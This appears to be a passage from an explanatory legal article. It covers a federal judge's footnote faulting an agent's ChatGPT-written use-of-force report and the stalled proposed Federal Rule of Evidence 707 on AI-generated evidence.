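A federal judge has counted the use of AI against officers' credibility, though in a civil case. In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a lawsuit by a journalists' organization and others over federal agents' conduct during the immigration crackdown in Chicago. A two-sentence footnote discussed ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Body-camera video had shown an agent asking the chatbot to write a report narrative from a brief description and several images.

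Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports "further undermines their credibility and may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", according to Above the Law, a legal news site. She found the inaccuracies by comparing the reports with body-camera footage, and gave AI use as a possible explanation for them.

Defense lawyers can cite the footnote for the general idea that a judge may consider how a report was written when deciding whether to believe its author. It also shows how they might learn about undisclosed AI use, since the agent's own camera recorded it. But the footnote sets no rule about when AI-written reports are acceptable, and the agent's method was much cruder than Draft One's. A chatbot given one sentence and a few pictures has to invent most of a narrative, while Draft One has a transcript.

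### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts have considered a rule for AI evidence, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, but it would do little about police reports. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, when the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Under the May 2026 draft, that party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain the system. The other side would also get reasonable notice.

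In most cases, the rule does not cover an AI-drafted police report. The report's narrative is supposed to be an officer's ordinary account of events, not expert testimony, and at trial the prosecution calls the officer to testify instead of introducing the report. The federal rules of evidence also generally do not apply to bail hearings or probable cause decisions, where the report has the most influence.

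The rule could apply to some tools that analyze footage. If a prosecutor offered software's conclusion that the man in a dark, blurry video was carrying a particular backpack, that might well count as the equivalent of an expert opinion. The committee's draft note would have judges consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. A tool that erased its output, as Draft One used to, would do badly on those criteria.

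The rule is still a proposal. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some commenters argued there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said prosecutors and others were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided to study it further before publishing it again, and in June the committee above it also declined to move it forward.

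Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium the committee scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if officials revive it, the rule would bind only federal courts, and most local police cases go to state courts.
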